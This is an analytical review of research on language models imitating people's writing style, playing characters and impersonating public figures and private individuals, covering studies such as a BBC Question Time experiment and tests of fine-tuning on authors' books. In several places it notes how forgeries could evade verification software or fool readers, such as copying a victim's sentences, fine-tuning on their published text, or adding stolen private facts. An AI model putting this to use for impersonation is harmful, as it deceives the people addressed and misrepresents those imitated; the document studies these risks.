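GPT-2's average perplexity was 29.5 on human essays and 15.2 on machine texts. Predicting the next word was therefore about as hard as guessing among 30 equally likely words in the human essays and 15 in the machine texts.

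According to Khan and colleagues, imitation is difficult because human writing regularly includes improbable words, while a language model tends to produce a likely one at every step. An author's unusual choices are part of the style, so the pressure to write fluently makes imitation harder. A machine text can match the author's sentence length and comma use and still lack the unexpected words.

Individual forgeries can't be identified with certainty from this gap. About 90% of the machine texts scored 20 or less, but so did 10% to 15% of the human ones. GPT-2 is also an old model, and the dividing score might be different with a newer one. Jemama and Kumar give separate averages for profiles (about 9 to 10) and for sample paragraphs (15 to 20), but none for continuations. The texts that matched their authors best may have been less predictable than the overall average.

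### The model's own style

A stricter test compares the distance between an imitation and its target with the usual distance between two people's writing. Sawant did this with bloggers from the collection Bhandarkar and colleagues had used. The open model Qwen 3 wrote posts from neutral summaries, and LUAR scored how similar groups of five posts were.

| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Two sets of posts by the same blogger | 0.756 |
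| Posts by two different bloggers | 0.626 |
| Blogger and imitation written with five samples | 0.508 |
| Blogger and text written with no information about them | 0.484 |
| Imitations of two different bloggers | 0.858 |

The imitations resembled their target bloggers less than two unrelated bloggers resembled each other, and they were very similar to one another. The samples did change the writing, because when Sawant compared the imitations with one another, two of the same blogger were more alike than two of different bloggers about 92% of the time. But the model was varying its own style rather than adopting the blogger's. Imitations by a second model, GLM-4, also resembled their targets less than unrelated bloggers resembled each other.

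Qwen 3 and GLM-4 are fairly small. Gupta and Ishihara tested how well six commercial models from December 2025 and January 2026 imitate 100 Amazon reviewers. For each reviewer, each model received three reviews, about 2,100 words in total, and wrote a new one about a different kind of product. The researchers counted an imitation as successful if its LUAR distance from the samples was below the threshold that best separates pairs of genuine texts by the same reviewer from pairs by different reviewers.

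| Model | Successful imitations |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% |

Gemini's lead came mostly from copying. For each version of the prompt, Gupta and Ishihara found about 700 sentences in Gemini's 200 reviews that exactly matched a sentence in the samples. They found 58 such matches when they compared the reviewers' own reviews with one another. Elsewhere, Gemini kept a long, distinctive sentence and changed only the product's name. It copied about as much when the prompt explicitly forbade copying.

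Gupta and Ishihara are right not to count this copying as imitation of style. A forger might not care about the distinction, though, because a victim's own sentences will sound like the victim, and the researchers accept that such texts could get past verification software for some authors. The other models mostly had the opposite fault, repeating favourite phrases from one review to the next less than the reviewers themselves did.

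Five of the six models imitated reviewers more closely when the reviewers' own reviews closely resembled one another (correlations of 0.37 to 0.66). Whether a reviewer's style was unusual made no consistent difference. The researchers had chosen the 100 most consistent writers among 2,144, so the models would probably have done even worse with typical reviewers. The low success rates agree with Zeng and Nini's finding that prompted GPT-4o imitations did not evade forensic verification.

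None of this proves that a reader would notice, because LUAR and similar programs detect regularities that people overlook. Gupta and Ishihara warn that even the weaker models' texts may mislead an ordinary recipient.

### Training a model on an author's books

Fine-tuning can change a model's default style, which prompting leaves in place. The best evidence for the effect of fine-tuning comes from a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues that covered 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood.

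The researchers hired 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes and paid them $75 per excerpt to imitate these authors in up to 450 words. The writers, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all received the same 20 sample passages, description of the author's voice and outline of the excerpt's content.

The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They cut each author's books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage, and trained the author's copy to turn the descriptions back into the original passages. They left the passages that the human writers had to imitate out of this training, and a check for copied wording found little overlap between the new texts and the originals.

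Readers saw a human and a machine excerpt without knowing which was which. For questions of style, they also saw the real author's version. The paper reports the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If readers choose the machine's excerpt with probability p, then:

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

The ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, so it makes preferences look stronger than they are. Expert readers' ratio for style was 8.16 after fine-tuning, which means they chose the machine's excerpt 74% of the time, just under three times as often as the human one. But The Decoder's *AI models can mimic famous authors' writing styles using just two books* reported that experts chose it eight times more often. The table converts all the ratios into percentages.

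| Readers and question | Chose the prompted model | Chose the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

Experts preferred human imitations of well-known authors to those of prompted models, even though the prompt included 20 passages of the authors' work. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute part of the improvement after fine-tuning to the disappearance of most of the clichés that had made the prompted texts recognizable as machine-written.

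The result is strong, but it compares the models with human imitators, not with the authors themselves. Readers judged which of two imitations came closer, so a winning text could still fall well short of the original. Each of the 30 fine-tuned models supplied only one excerpt. General readers also agreed poorly with one another about style. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.10 for the prompted texts and 0.26 for the fine-tuned ones, compared with 0.58 and 0.54 among the experts.

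Producing 100,000 words with a fine-tuned model cost a median of $81, while the human writers would have charged about $25,000. The model's raw text would still need editing to become a book. The amount of training text made little difference to readers' preferences. The Decoder notes that the model imitated Tony Tulathimutte, who had published two books, as well as it imitated Haruki Murakami.

Two books of 50,000 to 80,000 words each contain at least 100,000 words, nearly fifty times as much text as Gupta and Ishihara gave their models. Few private people have published that much, but a columnist, a blogger or a politician with years of speeches and articles may well have, so the poor results of prompting are less reassuring for them. Wang, Lau and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned model may memorise passages instead of learning the style, and their method tries to prevent this. They first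 train a model on plain restatements of an author's content to identify which of its internal signals carry subject matter, then suppress those signals while it learns the author's texts. By their measures, the resulting imitations were closer in style and copied less.

### Editing a draft by hand

Someone without the text or skill for fine-tuning could have a model write a draft and then correct the style by hand. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues tested this under favourable conditions, because the 81 participants were restoring their own style, not someone else's.

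Each participant worked on six short texts for which a personal voice matters, such as wedding vows, an apology or a message of condolence. They wrote two unaided. For the other four, they listed the details they wanted to include, and OpenAI's o4-mini turned the list into a draft of about 150 words. They then edited the draft until it sounded like them. The researchers compared the texts using LUAR.

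Participants' edits moved the drafts towards their own unaided writing (Hedges' g of 0.55) and away from typical machine text (−0.41). The drafts also moved more towards the participant's own style than towards other people's, so participants weren't just making them sound human. Some participants removed flowery phrases or dashes, and others changed single words, such as "assistance" to "help". Irregular punctuation and apparent typing errors also brought the texts closer to the participant's own style.

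Even so, the edited texts remained much closer to machine writing than to the participants' unaided writing (a difference of 1.43). Texts edited by different people also resembled one another more than each resembled its own editor's unaided work. The real gap may be somewhat smaller, because the study had only two unaided texts per person, written for different occasions from the edited ones, and the same person's style will differ between, for example, an apology and a set of wedding vows.

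The participants did not notice the gap and rated the edited texts as just as representative of their style as the ones they had written alone. Their ratings correlated only weakly with LUAR's scores (0.24). Fifty-eight of the 81 said they would want to write such texts in future by editing a machine's draft.

A forger would probably do worse than the writers themselves, since people know their own habits better than a stranger. But the remaining traces may not matter to human readers. Baumler and colleagues asked only the writers, so we don't know whether a spouse or an old friend would notice what the writers missed.

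## Answering in the role of an expert or a character

Someone posing as a politician in an interview has to sound like the politician and give suitable answers. The answers must draw on what the politician knows, keep to one point of view and hold up under a follow-up question. As evidence that language models can do this, Herbold and colleagues cite a theoretical paper on role-play and an experiment in which models answered as children and experts. Neither tested whether readers would believe the role.

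### Role-play as continuing a text

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), a theoretical paper, offers a way to talk about chatbots without treating them as people. A developer turns a program that predicts the next word into a chatbot by placing a hidden introduction before the conversation. The introduction describes a character, such as a helpful assistant, and usually includes some sample dialogue. The most likely continuation is then something that a person fitting the description might say. If the introduction describes a cardiologist or a vampire instead, the program responds in that role, because the novels, screenplays and interviews in its training data contain many examples of both.

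Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied one part in advance. Many possible characters fit the conversation at any point, and each new line rules some of them out. In their example, the game of 20 questions, a human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the other player gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits its earlier answers equally well.

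The same should happen with a person's life story. If neither the prompt nor the training data contains a senator's first job, a model playing the senator can still name a plausible one, and may name another in the next conversation. Shanahan and colleagues mention a simple remedy for the game, having the chatbot record its choice in text the player can't see. Doing the same for the senator would make the answers consistent, but they could still be false.

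Regenerating a reply also helps explain why a model made a false statement. A model whose training data ends before the 2022 football World Cup may name France, the 2018 winners, as champions every time, because a well-informed person in 2018 would have given the same answer. If the answer changes from one attempt to the next, the model is probably making it up.

The main gap in this account is that it describes base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. Shanahan and colleagues write that it is unclear how such training affects their metaphor. All commercial chatbots have had this training, which gives them a default character they can return to. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far models move from this default by tracking their internal activity. In conversations of up to 15 turns, the open model Qwen 3 32B stayed close to the assistant character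 while helping with code or writing. It moved much further away when the user discussed emotional problems or whether AI is self-aware.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports an argument that the assistant is a loosely defined fictional character. If so, role-play may still be a good description of what commercial models do, but they are much better practised at the assistant role than at others. The argument doesn't predict how well a model will play any particular role, and finding that out takes experiments.

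### Playing children and experts

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, use "impersonation" to mean taking on any role, and none of their roles is a real individual. They added a single clause to each task, telling the model to respond as if it were, for example, a four-year-old or a bird expert. They tested Vicuna-13B, a small open model, on all three tasks and ChatGPT on two.

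The first task was a game in which the player chooses ten times between two options with different hidden average payoffs. Vicuna played 12,000 games at each of five ages, from 2 to 20. It earned more when playing older characters, and a further test found no significant change between 20 and 60. To see how the strategy changed, the researchers fitted this equation:

P(choose option 1) = Φ(β₁ × V + β₂ × U)

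V is how much better option 1 has looked so far, U is how much more uncertain its payoff is than option 2's, and Φ converts the sum into a probability. A player with a high β₁ takes whatever looks best, and one with a high β₂ tries the less familiar option. As the character's age rose to 20, β₁ increased and β₂ fell. Psychologists have likewise found that children explore more than adults. Salewski and colleagues compared the model with those earlier findings, not with children playing the same game, so we know that the trend is right but not how closely the model's choices as a four-year-old match a real child's.

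For the second task, the models answered multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects from MMLU, a standard test. Vicuna was most accurate on average when answering as an expert in the subject, less accurate as an expert in a related subject, and least accurate as an expert in an unrelated field. ChatGPT's expert roles ranked the same way, but neutral roles, such as "a person" or "a student", worked about as well as the role of an expert in a related subject.

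Salewski and colleagues' result doesn't establish that expertise helps, because they had no control condition without a role, as Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) note in *Principled Personas*. The right role may have improved the answers, or the wrong one may have made them worse. A historian should do badly in a chemistry exam, so a model that loses marks in that role could be playing it well.

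In the third task, the models wrote descriptions of about 45 words for each of 200 kinds of bird and 196 kinds of car. The researchers removed the names, and image-recognition software tried to match photographs to the descriptions. With ChatGPT's descriptions of cars, the software was right about 4% of the time when ChatGPT played a two-year-old and 54.9% of the time when it played a 20-year-old. ChatGPT's descriptions worked about twice as well when it played the relevant expert, an ornithologist for birds or a mechanic for cars, as when it played the other expert.

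The persona's race and gender also affected how well the models described birds and cars, though they have nothing to do with knowing about either. ChatGPT described both better when playing a white person than when playing a black person. Vicuna described birds better as a white person and cars better as a black person. When a prompt gives only a label, the model evidently fills in the rest of the persona with stereotypes.

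The descriptions also show that the imitation was rough. The language became simpler for younger characters, from a ninth- or tenth-grade reading level for the "20-year-old" to a third- or fourth-grade level for the "two-year-old", by a standard estimate of reading difficulty. Even the simplest descriptions were therefore too advanced for a real toddler.

All three tasks measured how a role changes a model's performance and biases, but nobody judged whether a child or a mechanic might have given the answers. The study therefore supports the claim that models produce role-specific content only in the sense that the content changes with the role.

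### Whether expert roles still improve answers

Telling a model to be an expert became popular advice soon after ChatGPT appeared, and later studies added the control that the advice had lacked. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine open models on 27 tasks. An expert role helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Adding irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, was riskier and lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case.

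*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found that expert roles made small open models less accurate on factual questions. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a brief expert role and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a model correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when playing a mathematician. Expert roles did improve scores for writing and for extracting information from a text, where format and tone matter more.

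Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, put 1,140 open-ended questions to GPT-4o mini and had another model mark the answers out of 5. With a well-chosen expert role, the mark for depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. The overall average hardly changed (4.39 without the role, 4.38 with it). The role tended to improve answers when people wanted advice, especially on medicine and psychology, and to worsen them when people wanted an explanation.

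The most recent models show a similar trade-off. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took requests from real chatbot conversations in which the user had assigned a role, and ran each request with and without the role. The table shows the effect of the role on four of their eight models, in percentage points of each scale.

| Model | Expert depth | Complete, usable output | Obeying exact instructions |
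|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | −20.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −29.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −17.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −28.9 |

The exact instructions were rules that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. An AI judge scored the other two columns, and its scores agreed well with those of three human annotators. It is less clear whether the role made the answers more accurate, because measured accuracy rose or fell depending on which judge was used.

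Ji and colleagues also warn that roles lead models to add unsupported statistics, institutions and citations. In one example, a model playing a cardiologist added a made-up reference to a clinical guideline. But the average effect was small: the score for avoiding unsupported details fell by at most 2.5 points and rose slightly for two models, including GPT-5.4. Answers given in a role were longer, and the decline disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length.

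Many models sound more like experts when given an expert role, but the role doesn't reliably make them more accurate. Sounding like an expert may be enough for someone posing as a doctor to patients, but another doctor would be more likely to notice an invented guideline.

### Scoring a character

Developers get a model to play a particular character either by fine-tuning it on the character's dialogue or, more often in recent research, by putting a profile and some earlier dialogue in the prompt. Another model usually scores the replies by comparing them with the profile. *MemRole* (2026) lists the errors that count against a reply, including the wrong motives, the wrong voice, and revealing something the character would not know or would keep secret.

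Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested how well models play characters of different moral types, with 200 heroes, 200 flawed but good characters, 200 egoists and 200 villains. Each model received a profile and a scene and continued the story. An AI judge listed every lapse from the character's personality and rated its severity from 1 to 5:

score = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × M + 0.15 × T

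D is the total severity of all lapses, M is the severity of the worst one, and T is the number of times the character speaks. If a character speaks six times and has two lapses, with severities of 3 and 1, the score is 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.9, or 3.6.

The models' average scores were 3.21 for heroes, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on the flawed characters (3.37) but lost 0.48 points on the egoists. The models had most trouble with manipulative and deceitful characters, and often made them openly aggressive instead of cunning. Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which rewards models for being honest and considerate. That is plausible, but they did not compare the same models before and after such training, and villains may be harder to write. The model plays the most obvious version of the character, much as it does with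 the partisan stereotypes described earlier.

Benchmarks like this one use characters from well-known books, which the models may have memorized. Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, tested for this by replacing the character's name with a placeholder. On a Chinese benchmark of 77 characters, GPT-4o's average score for consistency with the character fell from 2.88 to 2.79 on a five-point scale. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell by 0.02 points, and Llama 3.1 405B did no worse without the name.

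These small losses suggest that the models relied mostly on the profile. But the researchers left the names of other characters in place, so a model could still recognise Harry Potter from a profile that mentions his friends Ron and Hermione. The test may therefore understate how much the models relied on memory. Peng and Chen hope that anonymous tests will indicate how well models can play little-known real people. That also depends on the quality of the profile, and few private individuals have one as detailed as that of a character in a novel.

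### Knowing too much

To play a character convincingly, a model must also avoid showing knowledge the character wouldn't have. *Staying In Character* (2026) notes that role-play tests mostly check whether a reply suits the character, and focus less on whether the character should know the facts in it.

In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this with 40 characters from five cultural regions, half real and half fictional. Some questions were to historical characters about modern things, and others were about people from outside the character's own world. In one round, the researchers asked the model whether the character knew of the thing or person. In a separate round, they asked it a factual question on the same subject, and one of the five options was "I cannot answer that question" or something similar.

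| Model | Correctly said that the character would not know | Correctly declined the factual question | Said the character would not know, but answered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% | 33.6% |

The models could usually identify the limits of a character's knowledge but often didn't keep to them. When asked about people from outside the character's world, GPT-5.5 gave a factually correct answer 519 times after saying that the character would not know the person. In 510 of those cases, it also answered a follow-up question correctly when playing the person it had been asked about, so the correct answers were rarely lucky guesses.

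The newer models did much better than GPT-4o. The quiz format may exaggerate the remaining problem, because four of the five options are answers, while a character in an open conversation could ask what the question means. Han and colleagues plan to test open conversations next.

A model playing a living politician could also show knowledge that the person lacks, but the mistake would be less obvious than a historical figure knowing about smartphones. The model might recite exact figures from a bill that the politician never worked on, or immediately answer a question when the real person would admit to not knowing.

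### Drifting back to the assistant

Most tests of role-play are short. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, play eight fictional characters in conversations of more than 100 rounds. An AI judge rated the replies for the character's knowledge, for style, and for staying in character, which included not mentioning being a language model. All three ratings declined as the conversations went on. The characters' personality scores also moved from their intended values towards those of the same model without a role.

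The decline was steeper when users asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, than when they interviewed the character. The role-play account can partly explain this difference, because interview questions keep adding text that suits the character, while a request for a recipe suits an assistant better than a character such as a vampire. But a base model would not be particularly likely to drift toward a polite assistant, so the direction of the drift probably comes from later training.

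*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews another explanation, that the role instruction loses influence as other text accumulates. It cites earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds. The conversations in *Persistent Personas?* always fit within the amount of text the models could process, so the instruction was still available to them. A model can also have information about a role without speaking in it. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes agents whose top-level instructions no longer contained the role. The character still appeared in the conversation, but the agents no longer spoke as that character in the first person.

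Hostile questions make it harder for a model to stay consistent. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) had models narrate interactive stories based on 100 films, while another model played a character who tried to break the plot. The character might claim, for instance, to have already taken a key from a locked room. GPT-5.2 did best, but only 42% of its stories were still free of contradictions after 20 turns. A persistent interviewer uses much the same tactics, but this figure doesn't apply directly to playing a character, because narrating a whole world is harder than playing one person in it.

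These failures matter little when the model writes a single answer, because it has no time to drift. They matter more in a long exchange, though a person operating the model can repeat the instruction, start a new conversation or delete a bad reply before anyone sees it, none of which the experiments allowed.

### What carries over to a real person

A model playing a public figure reproduces facts about that person well. It may have learned their career, offices and published positions in training, and a short profile can supply the rest. It should also keep a steady point of view, at least for a few replies, because a role instruction shifts both the content and the attitude of an answer. Neither requires access to the person or to private material.

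If a person has never published an opinion on an issue, a model can infer what someone with their record would probably think. For a loyal party member on a familiar issue, the guess will often be right. It is least reliable where the person's view differs from that of others with a similar record, and there the model is likely to give the stereotypical view. A reader who doesn't know the person's real view can't tell whether the guess is right.

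A model playing a politician can't infer from the public record what the politician said to a colleague last week or what they call their sister. It will often answer such questions anyway, and sound as confident as it does about the politician's voting record. Strangers seldom ask these questions, but friends and relatives can, and they know the answers. To fool them, an impersonator would have to get the private facts elsewhere, for example from stolen emails, and add them to the prompt.

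## Impersonating named people

In some experiments on impersonating real people, a model plays a public figure and members of the public judge the result. These judges found the imitations slightly more believable than the originals. In other experiments, the model plays a private individual, and that person's friends, relatives or colleagues judge it. In one such test, with 114 judges, fewer than half of even the best model's chats passed.

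### The *Question Time* experiment

On the BBC's *Question Time*, a panel of public figures answers the audience's questions about the week's news. Herbold and colleagues used transcripts of 30 episodes broadcast between June 2020 and November 2021, which contained 119 questions and 555 answers. They left out seven speakers who had no Wikipedia page and, after a few smaller exclusions, kept 520 answers by 112 people. About half of the panellists were politicians, and the rest included business people, journalists, medical experts and writers.

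GPT-4 Turbo then answered each question as the person who had answered it on air. The researchers used instructions similar to those Bhandarkar and colleagues had used for bloggers, telling the model to write about 200 words in a conversational tone and not to name the person. Apart from the question, the model received only the first paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article. The researchers checked the answers for refusals and mentions of being an AI, found none, and used all 520.

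In June 2024, a representative sample of 948 British adults rated the answers. The researchers told them that the material came from *Question Time*, but not that a model had written some of it. They assigned each person at random to one of three tracks:

- Track 1 showed a question, the speaker's name and one answer, either real or generated. Participants rated its authenticity, relevance and coherence.
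- Track 2 showed the real and the generated answer side by side. Participants compared them on the same three qualities and said whether their content was similar.
- Track 3 showed one answer with the speaker's name and the biography that the model had received. In some cases, the researchers attached a real answer to the wrong panellist, chosen at random.

Each participant judged eight answers, and each answer received at least two ratings per track. The table shows the size of the difference between imitations and real answers as a rank correlation r. Every difference favours the imitations and is statistically significant.

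| What participants saw | Authenticity | Relevance | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer and a name | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Both answers side by side | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| One answer, a name and a biography | 0.25 | not asked | not asked |

An r of 0.55 corresponds roughly to the imitations winning 78% of the comparisons with the originals and losing 22%, and an r of 0.28 to winning 64% and losing 36%. The model's lead was therefore very large on coherence and relevance, and modest on authenticity in two of the three tracks.

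The wording of the authenticity question also differed between tracks, according to the supplement to the preprint by Herbold and colleagues. In Track 1, participants said whether they agreed that the response "is authentic". In Track 3, they said whether it "came from the speaker described above". "Authentic" can also mean sincere, and a panellist who dodges a question may seem insincere even to people who are sure who is talking. Participants in Track 1 also answered questions about coherence and relevance, which may have influenced their answers about authenticity. The Track 3 question is the closest to what an impersonator cares about, and the imitations had their smallest lead on it. The safest conclusion is that people were at least as willing to attribute the imitations to the speaker as they were to attribute the speaker's own words to them.

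Participants rated real answers as less authentic under a wrong name than under the right one (r = 0.39). They rated the imitations as more authentic than the mislabelled real answers, by a larger margin (r = 0.59). But the researchers did not put any generated answers under wrong names, so we can't tell how much of the imitations' success came from suiting the person and how much from being well written. A sensible, well-written answer about hospital funding might have seemed authentic for many of the 112 panellists.

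### Familiar speakers and disagreement between raters

Herbold and colleagues asked participants in Track 3 how well they knew each speaker from public appearances, and analysed the more familiar cases separately. In this smaller group, the difference between imitations and real answers was no longer significant, although people who have often heard a politician speak should be harder to fool. The difference between real answers with the right name and those with the wrong name was not significant either.

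The second result suggests that the group was too small to be informative, since people who know a speaker should notice a wrong attribution more easily. Herbold and colleagues also attribute the result to the smaller sample, and point out that the ratings were distributed almost exactly as in the full data. Their explanation is reasonable, but it leaves open whether knowing a speaker helps people notice a wrong attribution.

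The familiarity scale is also confusing because it ranks "fairly familiar" below "somewhat familiar", an order that many English speakers would reverse. The paper describes the group as highly familiar with the speakers, although some members chose "somewhat familiar".

Participants who rated the same answer often disagreed. Herbold and colleagues measured their agreement with Cronbach's α, which for two raters with equally spread ratings depends on the correlation c between them:

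α = 2c / (1 + c)

The highest α in the study was 0.55, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38 between two raters. The paper still calls human judgment reliable, since few pairs of raters flatly contradicted each other about authenticity. The disagreement isn't a serious problem for the averages over 520 answers, because random disagreement tends to hide a difference rather than create one. But two raters who agree this weakly are too few to settle whether a single answer sounded like a given panellist, so the ratings can't identify which particular imitations were convincing.

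### Answers that took a different position

An imitation can be believable and still misrepresent what the person thinks. In Track 2, participants judged that 255 of the 520 pairs differed in content. The researchers picked 50 of these at random and classified them by hand.

| What the two answers did | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both answered and took the same position | 16 |
| Both answered and took different positions | 13 |
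| Both answered, with no position needed | 5 |
| Only GPT-4 Turbo answered the question | 14 |
| Only the panellist answered the question | 2 |

Different positions therefore made up 26% of the sample. Applying that share to all 255 pairs gives an estimate for the whole set:

0.26 × 255 ≈ 66 answers

66 / 520 ≈ 13%

With a sample of 50, the true figure could easily be anywhere between about 8% and 19%. The estimate also assumes that positions never differed in the other 265 pairs, which participants judged similar or neither similar nor different. It treats pairs where one side dodged the question as showing no difference, so the real share of misleading answers may be higher.

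The comparison is with what the panellist said on the programme. Dolan (2026), in *Voters find AI-generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech*, describes these cases as a departure from the politician's actual views, but the evidence doesn't establish this. Panellists may hold several views on an issue and mention only one, and half of them weren't politicians.

The positions may have usually matched partly because a politician's biography normally names their party, which reveals a lot about their positions. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* found that models' predictions of individual members' votes fitted existing research, in which national party is the main influence on members' votes. It also found that giving a model more information about a politician helps steer it, even though the model has probably read about that person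 in training.

Relevance is also a doubtful sign of good imitation. In 14 pairs the model addressed the question and the panellist did not, while the reverse happened in only two. Politicians often avoid questions on purpose, so a faithful imitation would sometimes avoid them too. GPT-4 Turbo got its high relevance scores partly by being unlike the people it was playing, and participants apparently didn't penalise it for this.

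A difference in content did not make an imitation seem less authentic either. The correlation between similarity of content and authenticity was only −0.16. Annette Hautli-Janisz, one of the researchers, calls this particularly problematic in a statement published by their employer, the University of Passau, because it would allow targeted misinformation about a speaker's point of view. The concern is reasonable, but the experiment did not test that kind of misinformation, because GPT-4 Turbo was free to choose a position that seemed plausible for the person. A forger would want a particular statement, perhaps one that the politician's supporters would find shocking. Herbold and colleagues acknowledge that they did not prescribe positions, and that future work needs to find out whether the imitations still seem authentic when positions are prescribed.

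### A different style that readers accepted

The instructions included no sample of the speaker's language. The researchers used *Question Time* only for questions and for real answers to compare with the generated ones, although 404 Media's *Scientists Asked AI to Impersonate 112 Public Figures* reports that they trained the chatbot on the programme. The university's statement says that the model had to imitate the guest's linguistic style, but the instructions only told it to mimic the person and didn't mention style.

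The generated answers were very different from the real ones in style. The table gives the significant differences.

| Feature | More common in | r |
|---|---|---|
| Words repeated from the question | Imitations | 0.98 |
| Variety of vocabulary | Imitations | 0.92 |
| Nominalisations | Imitations | 0.88 |
| Phrases such as "I think" | Real answers | 0.87 |
| Linking words such as "because" | Real answers | 0.24 |

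A nominalisation makes language more abstract by turning a verb or adjective into a noun, as in "the government's failure to act" instead of "the government failed to act". The imitations often repeated every important word in the question, which the panellists rarely did. The two kinds of answer did not differ significantly in sentence complexity or in the use of words like "should" and "must". Software could still tell them apart with 89% accuracy.

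The model seldom wrote "I think". Herbold and colleagues find this unsurprising because such phrases show that a speaker holds an opinion, and a model has none. But the model was playing people with opinions and could have copied the phrase. A simpler explanation is that speakers use "I think" to gain time, which a model doesn't need to do.

Participants still rated the imitations as more authentic, so the imitations did not have to match the politicians' style closely in this experiment. This helps to explain why prompting worked here but does poorly in studies that measure style. People reading one answer by a politician have no other text to compare it with, and most could not say how often that politician uses "I think".

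The abstract of the journal version makes the stronger claim that stylistic differences do not influence the judgments. The seven statistical tests on style don't establish this, because they compare real answers with generated ones and don't measure whether imitations closer to the speaker's style scored better. The model's own style may even have raised its scores, since repeating the question makes an answer look relevant.

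The style gap appears with other models too. In *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026), models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro imitated poets and politicians such as Wordsworth and Donald Trump. The imitations were more analytical and more positive in tone than the originals, and easier for a language model to predict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched Trump on a word-count measure of authentic-sounding language, but such matches were isolated.

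### Polished text against live speech

Participants read transcripts of answers the panellists had given on the spot, in front of cameras and sometimes a hostile audience, while the model's answers were finished prose. Dolan suggests that the model's answers may have seemed more authentic simply because they read like an edited press release. The 2025 comparison of GPT-4.1's speeches with those of expert debaters had the same weakness.

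Herbold accepts part of this criticism. He told 404 Media that the researchers had expected the model to do better on coherence because the setting was "a bit unfair". But the authenticity result really surprised him, because authenticity is supposed to be hard to fake and the panellists were appearing on one of Britain's biggest programmes.

A few participants noticed the problem as well. After learning that a model had written some of the answers, 248 participants left comments. Five pointed out that the panellists had no time to prepare, and seven said the high coherence had made them suspect AI. But 66 said the AI's answers were better than the human ones, and 26 said they couldn't tell the two apart.

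The researchers checked whether answer length, spelling errors or the way they had assigned the wrong speakers could explain the ratings, and concluded that this was highly unlikely. These checks are useful but leave other explanations open. A transcript with perfect spelling can still contain false starts, repetitions and sentences that never make a point, which could also have affected the ratings. Herbold and colleagues concede that they can't rule out other factors introduced by their design.

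A fairer test would have an editor tidy the real answers into written prose without changing their content, or compare the imitations with articles and press releases by the same people. The imitations' lead on authenticity would probably shrink and might disappear. Even without that small lead, an imitation would still be about as convincing as the real thing. A polished style could be a drawback if a forger claimed that the text was a transcript. In *Artificially Intelligent Political Agents* (Buchner, 2024), models debated as Churchill, Marx and Machiavelli. The five readers found the imitations convincing, but the debate read more like a written exchange than a live one.

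The experiment also covers just one programme, one country and one model. *Question Time* suits impersonation fairly well, since each answer is short and stands on its own. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, was already old when the journal version appeared in July 2026. Newer models have more factual knowledge and would probably make fewer mistakes about a politician's positions. Most of the commercial models that Gupta and Ishihara tested imitated Amazon reviewers badly, so newer models may not match a politician's style much more closely, but this experiment suggests that the public might not notice.

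### Impersonating someone to people who know them

Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) tested a harder case in *IMPersona* by having models imitate 12 private individuals in text chats with 114 people who knew them. The participants were mostly computer science students in their early twenties. They knew that their partner might be an AI, and the researchers told them after each chat whether it was.

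Each chat lasted three minutes and began with one of 120 suggested topics. Some topics, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, required little personal knowledge, while others, such as a favourite holiday, were about the person's life. The researchers delayed the model's replies to match the typing speed of the person it was playing. Judges then rated their partner from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human). The pass rate is the share of chats in which the judge decided they had been talking to a human.

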